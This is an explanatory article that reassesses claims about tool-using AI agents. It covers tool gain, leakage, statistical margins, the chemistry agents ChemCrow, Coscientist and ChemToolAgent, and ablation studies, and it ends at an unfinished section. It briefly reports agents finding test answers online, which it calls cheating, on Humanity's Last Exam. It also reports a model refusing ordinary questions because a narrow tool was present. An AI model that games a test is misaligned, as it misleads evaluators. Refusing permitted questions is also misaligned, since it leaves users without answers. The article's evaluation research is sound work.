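# AI agent breakthroughs reassessed: how much the tools added

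## What tools add to a language model, and what a breakthrough claim asserts

AI agents are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually by using other software or laboratory equipment. Since about 2022, developers have connected language models to search engines, code interpreters, scientific databases, simulators and robots, and have reported large jumps in test scores and, in some cases, discoveries. Other researchers have since rechecked many of these reports, confirming some claims, scaling back others and rejecting the rest.

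### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, according to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a code interpreter, a database or a laboratory instrument. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

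That software, together with the prompts, is the scaffold. It determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. Many developers call all of this a harness. Hugging Face uses "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that usage varies. The distinction matters little for reading test results because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states, a test of an agent always tests the model and its scaffold together. The base model is the language model inside an agent, run without tools.

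Much of the current design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The agent has a simple Wikipedia interface that lets it search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The model first writes the thought that it needs both founding dates, then requests a search for one title. The scaffold runs the search and returns the opening sentences of the article, which give 1844. The model notes the date and requests the other article, which gives 1989. It then compares the two years in a last thought and uses the finish action to submit the name of the older magazine.

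The two searches here could run in either order, but order often matters. If the question were where the older magazine's founder was born, the agent would have to establish the dates before it could look up the founder. A tool chain is a series of calls in which later steps depend on the output of earlier ones, and a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it.

A model without tools might also have answered the magazine question from memory, so the fact that a model called a tool proves little about whether the tool helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say what a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote and ran code before answering, but the code only reloaded and displayed the original picture, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools gave the correct answer on its first try.

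### Tool gain and human uplift

Measuring what the tools added takes a second run without them:

Tool gain = score with tools − score without tools

Both scores must come from the same model, on the same tasks, with the same budget of attempts and computing. A matched control is a comparison run that differs from the agent run only in what is being tested. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for agents that can crop and zoom into images.

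The gain from tools can be negative. Guo and colleagues tested DeepEyesV2, an agent that writes code to examine pictures. On TreeBench, a test of visual understanding, it scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without, a gain of 8.4 points. On MathVista, which poses mathematical problems with images, it scored 72.5% with tools and 73.8% without, a loss of 1.3 points. These comparisons are imperfect because the developers had trained the model to use tools and the tool-free run forbade them, which may have lowered the tool-free score and overstated what the tools added.

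Access to tools can lower a model's score because it changes which tasks the model solves. Ma and colleagues show that tool gain equals the share of tasks that the model fails alone but solves with tools, minus the share that it solves alone but fails with tools. A small net gain can therefore hide many changes in both directions. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) counted these changes for models with access to PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Among the questions where the simulator returned the least text, GPT-5.2 lost half of the answers it had got right without the tool, while a Sonnet model from Anthropic lost 9.1%. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) instead divides the gain into the loss from writing in the required format, the overhead of the calling procedure, and the effect of running the tool, which is the only part that can supply new information.

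Tool gain compares an AI system with tools to the same model without them, whereas human uplift measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, the control group usually keeps ordinary internet access. An agent whose tool gain comes entirely from a search engine could therefore give little uplift to people who can search for themselves, while an agent with no tool gain could help them a great deal because its base model already knows things they don't. Published work does not always keep the two measures separate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has applied "uplift" to changes between versions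 of a model, while the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to what bad actors could do with AI.

### Five premises behind a headline

Headlines about agents tend to take the form "an agent with tools discovered X". A-Lab, a robotic laboratory credited with dozens of new compounds, produced one; so did The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers from idea to manuscript. A claim of this form needs five premises:

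1. The score was not contaminated.
2. The result is correct.
3. The result is new.
4. The tools caused it, and not the base model, extra attempts or human help.
5. It would happen again.

Contamination usually means leakage, in which a system finds the answers to a test instead of working them out. Web search makes this easy when the answers are online. Correcting for leakage may barely change a score. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method flagged three more cases of cheating. A gain can also remain after leaks are blocked. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of results for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, after the testers had blocked known sources of the answers and marked confirmed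 cases of copying as wrong. The 7.9-point difference is substantial, but the run with tools could use up to 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so it is a tool gain in the strict sense only if the run without tools could use a comparable number.

Establishing that a result is correct requires an external checker, such as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement, that works independently of the model. A test score provides only part of this check. Yao and colleagues read samples of runs that had ended in the correct answer and found false reasoning or invented facts in 14% of runs where the model only reasoned, compared with 6% where it could also search. The search tool made the reasoning behind correct answers sounder, an improvement that the score alone does not measure.

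A proof can pass every check for correctness and still repeat a theorem from an obscure journal, so showing that a result is new requires a separate search of the literature. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found a reported method for checking novelty in only nine (38%).

A matched control helps test whether tools caused a gain. In the original ReAct experiments, the agent scored 60.9% on Fever, a test of judging factual claims, and the same model reasoning without tools scored 56.3%. Search's apparent gain of 4.6 points shrank to 0.5 when the model alone answered each question 21 times and submitted its most common answer, which scored 60.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the agent scored 27.4%, while the model alone scored 29.4% with one attempt and 33.4%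 with 21. The comparison with 21 attempts puts the agent at a disadvantage, since it had only one. Search did help when the two methods were combined, with the best combinations scoring 64.6% on Fever and 35.1% on HotpotQA, higher than either method by itself.

How much a tool helps also depends on the scaffold. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that web search raised the accuracy of one agent design in 83.3% of runs, with a median improvement of 35.7%, but that other designs did not benefit equally. Comparing the tasks on which an agent used a tool with those on which it did not cannot establish the tool's effect, because the agent chooses when to use the tool and may do so on easier or harder tasks. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) therefore treats its own tool-by-tool figures as correlations. Human help is another possible explanation for an agent's results. In 21 of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues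 examined, people took part at some disclosed point, for instance by choosing the topic or approving steps.

How likely a result is to happen again depends partly on how many tries it took. An agent that succeeds three times in four on a task will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only about 42% of the time. Which number to report depends on the use. Selective reporting, or showing the best runs or examples without saying how many others there were, is a problem. Developers disclosed how they had chosen the results they showed for two-thirds of the systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, but released the random seeds or execution records that would let an outsider retrace a run for only 38%.

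A reassessment may refute one of these premises without refuting the others. If a chemist finds an agent's "new" compound in a database from the 1970s, the compound isn't new, but the synthesis may still be correct, repeatable and attributable to the tools. If the base model turns out to reach the same result alone, the discovery is still real, but the tools don't deserve the credit. The headline as worded is false in both cases, though it would be wrong to conclude that "the result was debunked". The opposite mistake is to let strength on one point make up for weakness on another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against this in studies of people, where a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure gives a credible answer to the wrong question.

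### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives 200 tasks to a model and to an agent built on it. The model scores 50% and the agent 70%, and the developer announces that the tools added 20 points. A second team finds that the agent's web search could reach pages with some of the answers, and that the agent made several attempts at each task and submitted the most common answer, while the model made only one. The team blocks the pages, reruns the agent, and gives the model the same number of attempts and the same voting rule.

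| Run | Score | Estimated tool gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 50% | |
| Agent, as first reported | 70% | 20 points |
| Agent, leaked answers blocked | 64% | 14 points |
| Model alone, as many attempts as the agent | 57% | 7 points |

Of the original 20 points, leakage accounts for 6 and extra attempts for 7. The other 7 remain, so the retained share, which is the fraction of a first reported effect that survives reassessment, is 0.35.

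The 200 tasks are a sample of the tasks the developer might have chosen, so the 7-point gain has a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks, each marked right or wrong, as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. That is 3.4 points for the agent and 3.5 for the model. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 3.4² + 3.5², or about 4.9 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.6. The 95% interval for the tool gain therefore runs from −2.6 to +16.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the second team reports "no significant gain".

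This calculation throws information away, because both runs used the same tasks. Tasks differ in difficulty. With two separate sets, one run may get the easier set by luck, and the luck ends up in the difference between the scores. With a single set, a hard task pulls both scores down together and its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The paired formula takes account of this:

SE(difference)² = SE(agent)² + SE(model)² − 2 × *r* × SE(agent) × SE(model)

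Here SE is the standard error and *r* is the task-by-task correlation between the two runs. If *r* is 0.5, there are roughly 97 tasks that both runs solve, 55 that neither solves, 31 that only the agent solves and 17 that only the model solves. The margin then shrinks from 9.6 points to 6.8 and the interval runs from +0.2 to +13.8, so the same scores now show a barely significant gain.

A result that only just reaches significance deserves some suspicion. Under the guidelines for randomized trials, a new causal claim needs a *p*-value below 0.005 to count as well supported, and the paired result here has one of about 0.04. Real margins of error also tend to be wider than the reported ones. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for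 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A model's answers also vary from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

### No significant gain and negligible gain

The unpaired interval, −2.6 to +16.6, is just as compatible with tools that add nothing as with tools that add 15 points, a gain most developers would welcome. "No significant gain" therefore means only that the test could not rule out zero, and a small enough test can almost never rule it out. In Miller's fictional figures, a gap of 2.5 points between two models is significant on an exam of 5,000 questions, but a gap of 3.1 points is not significant on one of 164.

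To show that a gain is negligible, a team has to say beforehand how large a gain would matter, and then obtain an interval that excludes any gain of that size. If 3 points would matter, the whole interval must lie below 3, and neither interval in the invented example comes close. Setting the threshold first stops anyone from picking one that suits the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method, known as equivalence testing, with bounds fixed in advance.

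Meeting this requirement takes many tasks. Even if the agent and the model scored exactly the same, with the spread and correlation above, getting the margin below 3 points would take more than 1,000 tasks in a paired comparison, or about 2,000 in an unpaired one. A reassessment on 200 tasks can show that a 20-point claim was far too high, but it has little power to show that the tools added nothing.

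## Chemistry agents compared with the same models without tools

In 2023 two research groups connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to chemical software and laboratory robots, and reported that the agents could plan and carry out syntheses. Neither group ran a large comparison with GPT-4 alone. In 2024 a third group ran a large comparison of newer models with and without tools, using more tools than the earlier groups, and found large gains on some chemistry problems and apparent losses on others.

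### ChemCrow and Coscientist

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an agent that connects GPT-4 to 18 tools. The tools include a literature search, a Python interpreter, a converter from chemical names to structures, checks against lists of explosives and chemical weapons, and IBM software that predicts reactions and plans syntheses. ChemCrow runs in the ReAct loop described above.

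One request was to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow searched for a suitable compound, found DEET, and converted its name into SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. It passed the structure to IBM's planner and sent the resulting procedure to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. The laboratory's software checks procedures before running them and can reject one, for example, for using too little solvent. ChemCrow can revise a rejected procedure until it passes, and then asks the user for permission to start.

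The robot made DEET and three known catalysts, and mass spectrometry found molecules of the expected mass. A matching mass alone does not rule out a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. ChemCrow also trained a small statistical model to search a library of chromophores, which are light-absorbing molecules, for one that absorbs at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule it suggested, which was new and absorbed at 336 nanometres.

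*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented Coscientist, an agent in which a GPT-4 "planner" can search the web, run Python, look up technical documentation and run experiments. In the main laboratory test, the planner had to use a set of stock solutions to carry out Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard palladium-catalysed reactions that join carbon fragments. It looked up conditions on the web, chose reagents, calculated volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program used the wrong name for a heating-module function, which the planner corrected after consulting the documentation. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions. Both reactions gave the expected products, which the group identified by comparison with reference compounds.

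Boiko and colleagues also credit Coscientist with optimising reactions. They tested this without laboratory work, using two published datasets that list the measured yield for every combination of conditions. The model proposed a combination, received its yield from the dataset and tried again, up to 20 times. The score was the margin by which the best yield so far exceeded the average yield, as a share of the largest possible margin. GPT-4 outscored a standard optimisation algorithm, but this measure is generous because the best of 20 random picks would usually beat the average too.

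*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,078 chemistry tasks for agents, uses the same two datasets but scores more strictly, giving credit only for beating the best yield expected from an equal number of random experiments. On this scale, where 1 means finding the best conditions, the highest average among 14 recent models was 0.46. On the Suzuki tasks, the three models with the best overall scores started with XPhos or SPhos, two well-known ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and alter its behaviour). These models rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which gave the highest mean yield in most of these tasks.

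### GPT-4 and human chemists as judges

Bran and colleagues, who built ChemCrow, wrote that "new capabilities emerge" when GPT-4 has tools, and Boiko and colleagues made a similar claim about Coscientist. These general claims rested on few tasks, 14 for ChemCrow and six for Coscientist. In one of the six, models with and without web search wrote recipes for seven common compounds, and the recipes were scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 with web search earned full marks in every trial for four compounds, and it was the only system to produce an acceptable recipe for ibuprofen. It did worse than some models without web search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, perhaps because these compounds are so common that the models already knew the recipes.

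Four chemists rated the answers of ChemCrow and of GPT-4 alone on all 14 tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports average accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks that it could answer from memory, such as the syntheses of paracetamol and DEET. DEET is one of the four compounds the robot made, so the base model could already give that synthesis without tools. The 56 sets of ratings cover only 14 tasks, with four opinions on each, so they are weaker evidence than ratings of 56 separate tasks would be. The developers chose the tasks with chemists and acknowledge that the choice may be biased.

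Bran and colleagues then had GPT-4 mark the same answers in the role of a teacher, and it rated the answers from GPT-4 without tools higher. It tended to give high marks to fluent, complete-looking text, even when that text included invented facts that the chemists caught. In the journal version, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) conclude that such a judge is unusable where factual accuracy matters, because a model can't mark answers to a question it lacks the knowledge to answer itself.

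That explanation is plausible, but the comparison had another flaw. The chemists rated whether the chemistry was correct, while GPT-4 was told to grade only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was sound. A judge with reference answers and instructions to check facts might have agreed more closely with the chemists. GPT-4 was also one of the two systems being judged.

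Many later tests replace the judge with fixed rules, which have the opposite weakness because they can reject good answers. Crucible accepts a synthesis plan only if one of the plan's routes matches the route in a patent. The two DeepSeek models in the test lost more credit to valid routes that differed from the patent than to unusable routes.

### The same models with and without 29 tools

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a larger successor to ChemCrow and compared it with its base models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of its 29 tools, 16 were new and six were improved versions of ChemCrow's tools, some of which had stopped working.

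The specialised problems came from SMolInstruct, a collection of 14 tasks involving molecules and reactions, with 50 examples of each. The exam questions came from three larger tests: 70 high-school and college questions from MMLU, 223 college calculation problems from SciBench and 93 graduate-level questions from GPQA. Yu and colleagues ran the exam questions three times and averaged the scores. The table gives results in percent for four of the specialised tasks and all three exams. Its last column gives the score of a specialist program that is not a language model.

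| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools | Specialist program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure to systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 54 |
| Side effects of drugs | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| Forward synthesis (predict the product) | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Retrosynthesis (predict the ingredients) | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | |
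| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 | |

Most of the gains on specialised tasks are far too large to be chance, even with 50 examples per task. But the agents barely outperform the specialist programs. On retrosynthesis, the program alone scores 42%, and so does each agent. The language model identified which program to run and gave it the right input. This helps people who cannot run the program themselves, but it does not improve the predictions. The score on naming is probably higher because the agent can look compounds up in a database before falling back on a prediction.

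Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *ChemHTS*, which tested GPT-4o on 100 problems of designing a molecule to fit a description. GPT-4o alone matched the reference molecule in 1% of cases. It matched 35% when given ChemDFM, a language model specialised in chemistry, as a tool, and 34% when also given a name-lookup tool. ChemDFM alone matched 32%. A sequence of tool calls tuned on separate training problems reached 38%. With only 100 problems, the differences among the scores from 32% to 38% are too small to be reliable.

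The exam losses are less certain than the specialised gains. If the paired runs are as closely correlated as in the invented example above (*r* = 0.5), GPT-4o's loss of 9.5 points on MMLU has a margin of error of about 10 points. Pooling MMLU and GPQA gives losses of 7.9 points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Claude, each with a margin of about 7. The evidence of harm is therefore modest, but both pooled intervals exclude a gain of more than one point, which is fairly strong evidence that this set of tools, used in this way, gave no broad benefit on these two exams. The loss on a full exam would probably be smaller, because Yu and colleagues had removed MMLU questions that every model answered correctly in early trials.

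### Why the exam scores fell

A chemist and two doctoral students classified 102 errors that the GPT-4o agent made on the specialised tasks and 64 that it made on MMLU. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% were tool errors, in which the agent usually chose the right program and used it properly but the program's prediction was wrong. On MMLU, more than 90% were reasoning errors. One question asked what remains after a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. The agent's code calculated both amounts correctly, and the model stated that the rubidium needed less bromine than was available. It then wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

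These percentages do not show that tools caused the reasoning errors. Nearly all the errors a model can make without tools are reasoning errors, and the analysis did not classify the base models' errors for comparison.

Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may lose track of the problem because it has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output while the text it works from keeps getting longer. It may also be confused by tool output that is wrong or conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

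Confusing tool output seems to explain few of the exam errors. Tool errors were a small minority on MMLU, although there were clear cases, such as a web search that returned silicon instead of calcium as the element with the lowest electron affinity. The classification may undercount tool errors because it counts a misread tool output as a reasoning error.

The problem looks larger on one specialised task, predicting toxicity. A specialist program scored 90% by itself, while the GPT-4o agent scored 82% and the Claude agent 58%. One of the GPT-4o agent's runs suggests a reason. The prediction tool correctly rated a compound as unlikely to be toxic (7.85% probability), but its output included a warning that the prediction might be inaccurate. The agent then consulted PubChem, a chemical database, got the opposite answer and followed it.

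Overload explains the exam results better, though the length of the text was probably not the main problem. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, the base models' MMLU scores changed by less than two points. The GPT-4o agent's score rose from 71.0% to 75.7%, and the Claude agent's rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% of Claude alone. Worked examples lengthen the text, so they should have lowered the agents' scores if length were the main problem. More likely, the models were unused to alternating between thoughts and tool calls. In one failure, the agent called no tools and chose an option it had ruled out in its analysis. A run that kept the procedure but disabled the tools would have tested this explanation directly.

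Training should help if the procedure is the problem. Yu and colleagues suggested dividing the work among several agents, and *CheMatAgent* (2025) did so, combining several models with a tree search over possible tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, outperforms tree search on chemistry tools, so one trained model can apparently handle all the roles.

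The only exam gain without worked examples was Claude's 5.2 points on SciBench. A simple explanation is that SciBench consists of calculations, and the Claude agent often used Python to do them. GPT-4o had the same interpreter but gained nothing, so access to Python was not enough by itself.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Tools still improve results on specialised chemistry work in 2026. Liu and colleagues gave 14 models 75 tools for designing molecules, planning syntheses, running simulations and interpreting measurements, then repeated the test with all tool calls disabled. On a scale of 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.545 with tools and from 0.129 to 0.242 without. Every model scored higher with tools, by between 0.15 and 0.33. The test did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current scores may be higher.

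A small part of this gain comes from the design of the test. In the optimisation tasks, a model scores zero unless it has tested the conditions it reports, which is impossible without tools. One group of simulation tasks also requires output files. These two groups account for at most 3 of the 31 points gained by GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring model.

Liu and colleagues also observe that stronger models benefit more from tools. This is partly because they rank models by their scores with tools, which include the gain. The pattern is weaker when models are ranked by their scores without tools. Gemma-4-26B has the lowest score without tools but gains 27.5 points, more than several models that start well above it.

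Between ChemToolAgent and Crucible, the kinds of errors changed more than the gains from tools did. In ChemToolAgent's specialised tasks, one call to the right program often returned the answer, so nearly every error came from the program. Crucible's tasks require more judgement about which calculations to run and whether to trust the results, and reasoning errors are common. For one molecule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations, but the software rejected four for exceeding the computing budget. The model wrote that the remaining results were not enough, but estimated the missing value anyway and submitted an energy twice the correct one. In another case, a tool's output showed that a proposed structure had the wrong molecular formula, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked it first. Seven design tasks had no solution, so the correct response was to submit no molecule, but the agents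 submitted one in 90 of 98 attempts.

Some tasks are out of reach without tools, whatever the model. In the simulator test *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, longer reasoning did not make up for the missing simulator. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tested whether agents could work out the cost of a reaction from suppliers' quotes. Across models, accuracy had a 0.98 correlation with the average number of tool calls, and models that made almost no calls got almost nothing right. Within most of the leading models, however, failed runs used more calls than successful ones, often because the agent kept requesting quotes without settling on a product. The correlation across models therefore does not mean that a given agent would do better with more calls.

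Evidence on exam questions is thinner. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) gave ChemCrow and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions at four levels, from elementary school to an Indian university entrance exam. ChemCrow scored 97%, 98%, 84% and 68%, and GPT-4o scored 95%, 98%, 84% and 71%. ChemCrow was run unmodified, so the small differences may also reflect different underlying models. Both systems are now old. The losses of 2024 also don't hold for all exams, since Claude Mythos Preview, as noted above, did better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

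### How much of the 2023 claims survives

The syntheses took place, and the later tests give no reason to doubt them. The claim to novelty rests on a single chromophore, whose wavelength was 33 nanometres off target. The optimisation result only shows performance on lookup tables.

GPT-4 could not have run a robot without tools, so the tools made the syntheses possible. The agent's contribution is less clear. In the journal version, Bran and colleagues concede that a person with the same tools could probably have used them one at a time and got the same result. ChemCrow added automation, which could matter a good deal to a chemist who does not know the software, but nobody measured that benefit in these experiments.

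Outsiders also had limited means of repeating the work. The public version of ChemCrow has 12 of the 18 tools. Boiko and colleagues withheld Coscientist's full code and prompts for safety reasons until the United States regulates such systems. They released a simpler version that may not give the same results.

Later comparisons indicate that tools help language models with chemistry a great deal when they supply a prediction, a measurement or a price that the model cannot produce itself, but much less reliably when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. The 2023 experiments did not show that tools improve a model's chemistry in general. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that most applications of language models to catalysis are still proofs of concept that depend on narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight.

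## Separating the effect of tools from the model, the search budget and the scaffold

A comparison between an agent and its base model, such as ChemToolAgent's, usually changes more than the tools, since the prompt and the amount of computing differ too. Researchers have therefore tried changing one thing at a time. They forbid the tools, blank out the tools' output, offer random or irrelevant tools, or let a simpler system make as many attempts or spend as much money as the agent. Most of this work dates from 2026. In some fields, researchers found that tools contributed less than previously thought, and in others they confirmed the tools' contribution.

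### Taking the tools away

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test. Guo and colleagues ran one on DeepEyesV2, whose scores on two tests appear above, and on Thyme, another agent that writes code to examine pictures. They ran both agents on 15 tests covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics, then repeated the tests with a prompt that forbade code. For a second comparison, they rewrote examples from DeepEyesV2's data pool to remove every tool call, then trained a "pure-text" model on them.

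Neither agent consistently outperformed its own tool-free version. This is not surprising for Thyme, which seldom used its tools. With tools available, it solved 16,934 problems but called a tool on only 804 problems, solved or unsolved, so at least 95% of its successes involved no tool call.

Thyme's results also suggest that forbidding tools can lower a model's score beyond the loss of the tools' help, as suspected above for DeepEyesV2. On MathVerse, a test of math problems with diagrams, Thyme scored 47.3% with tools available and 41.6% with code forbidden, a difference of about 220 problems. But it called tools on only 123 problems across all six reasoning tests, so losing those calls can't explain at least 100 of the lost answers. The most likely cause is the ban itself.

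Removing a tool only at test time can also miss its effect on training. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained an agent on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in photographs. The agent could zoom in on part of a picture, and did so in about 20% of its early attempts but only about 2% by the end. Forbidding the zoom after training would therefore change almost nothing. The agent still reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for an otherwise identical agent that could not zoom during training or testing. Early zooming may have helped the model learn, but confirming the 1.1-point gap would take repeated training runs.

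### Comparing the problems solved

Averages hide such changes, so Guo and colleagues also took every problem that an agent solved with tools and checked whether the same agent without tools, or the pure-text model, had solved it too. The table gives the totals over all 15 tests.

| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with tools | 17,335 | 16,934 |
| Also solved by the same agent with tools forbidden | 85.0% | 91.4% |
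| Also solved by that agent or by the pure-text model | 93.2% | 96.0% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, which attributes only 6.8% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 4.0% of Thyme's to the tools. That row pools two no-tool settings and counts a problem as solved without tools if either setting solves it. Adding a setting can only raise the share of problems counted this way. For example, a problem that a model solves half the time has a 75% chance of being solved in at least one of two independent runs. The pure-text model is also a separately trained system, so its successes show that a problem is solvable without tools, but not that DeepEyesV2 could have solved it without them.

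The middle row is the closer comparison, and it more than doubles the share that might be due to tools, to 15.0% for DeepEyesV2 and 8.6% for Thyme. These figures probably overstate the tools' effect, because a second run with tools would also fail on some of the problems that the first run solved, and nobody measured how many. Guo and colleagues repeated their tests and found that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but a model's average score can stay stable even if the problems it solves change considerably.

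Counting both the problems a model gets right only with tools and those it gets right only without them avoids some of this difficulty. Of the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it solved 9.3% that its tool-free version got wrong and missed 9.4% that its tool-free version solved. The figures for Thyme are 4.5% and 4.0%. Chance variation would produce similarly balanced gains and losses if the tools contributed nothing, but so would tools that helped and harmed equally often.

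The tools may still have helped on some tests. Only 0.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, were on problems that neither no-tool setting solved, compared with 25.7% on MathVision, a set of hard mathematical problems. Part of that difference is probably luck, because a model is less likely to repeat its successes on hard problems.

### Blanking the output and suggesting random tools

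A more precise ablation keeps the agent's procedure intact and removes only the information the tool supplies. Guo and colleagues edited finished runs, keeping the agent's code but replacing its result with an empty placeholder, and then had the model answer again. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% with blank results and 83.3% with tools forbidden. Most of the apparent gain from tools therefore remained when the tool returned nothing. Writing the code may help the model organise its answer, or forbidding code may have hurt its performance. The tool's output did matter on MathVerse, where DeepEyesV2 fell from 52.2% to 48.0% with blank results, slightly below its tool-free score of 48.6%.

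Medical trials use a placebo to separate a drug's effect from the effect of being treated. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) applied the same idea to a memory for agents, which records which tool followed which in past successes and suggests two tools to call next at each step. Across nine models and two sets of tasks, the better of two such memories gave a statistically significant gain in only 4 of 18 cases. On ToolSandbox, one of the two sets, it also needed 2.7 times as many calls to the model.

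To find out where the gains came from, Hwang and colleagues replaced the suggested tools with random ones, removed the suggestions, or supplied the correct tool. They also replaced the memory with one instruction not to answer or give up before trying the available tools. The table gives the ToolSandbox scores on a scale of 0 to 1.

| What the agent received | Mistral-Small-3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-E4B |
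|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| Memory's own suggestions | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| Random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| Memory procedure without suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| Correct tool suggested | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| No memory, one added instruction | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

The instruction beat the memory on two models and nearly equalled it on the third, with almost no extra calls to the model. In the tasks that turned from failure to success, agents made about twice as many tool calls as before, so the benefit seems to come from persistence. The content of the suggestions still mattered. With Mistral-Small, removing the suggestions kept nearly all of the memory's gain, but random suggestions kept less than half, so bad advice apparently did some harm. Correct suggestions gave the best score on two of the three models, but this memory's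 suggestions were right at only 30% of the decisive steps that Hwang and colleagues checked by hand in Mistral-Small's improved runs. When they stored the same experience as short written lessons, the gain was significant in 9 of the 18 cases.

### Harm from a tool that nobody needs

A tool can also lower a score without being called. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory, in ten subjects, and paired each subject with a tool that does not help. For example, the tool available for a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather looks up the current weather in a city. Six models answered each question with and without the tool available, so the tool's presence was the only difference.

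The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it, but the drop varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case it correctly named the anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% and called the tool in 76% of trials, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its losses than of Flash-Lite's. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one percentage point, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing.

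Some models apparently respond as if a narrow tool limits what they may discuss. Paturi and colleagues tested this by adding a short instruction that tools are optional and do not restrict the model's general knowledge. The average on questions that did not require the tool rose to 88.0%. But the instruction lowered some models' accuracy on questions that did require it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these dropped from 95.4% to 86.8%.

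None of the six models was a flagship by the end of 2026, and each question ran only once per condition, but a fall of 35 points over 3,000 trials is far too large to be chance. A test that includes many questions the tool cannot help with may therefore understate how useful the tool is on the others. Changing the prompt may remove much of the loss.

### Large gains from a simulator

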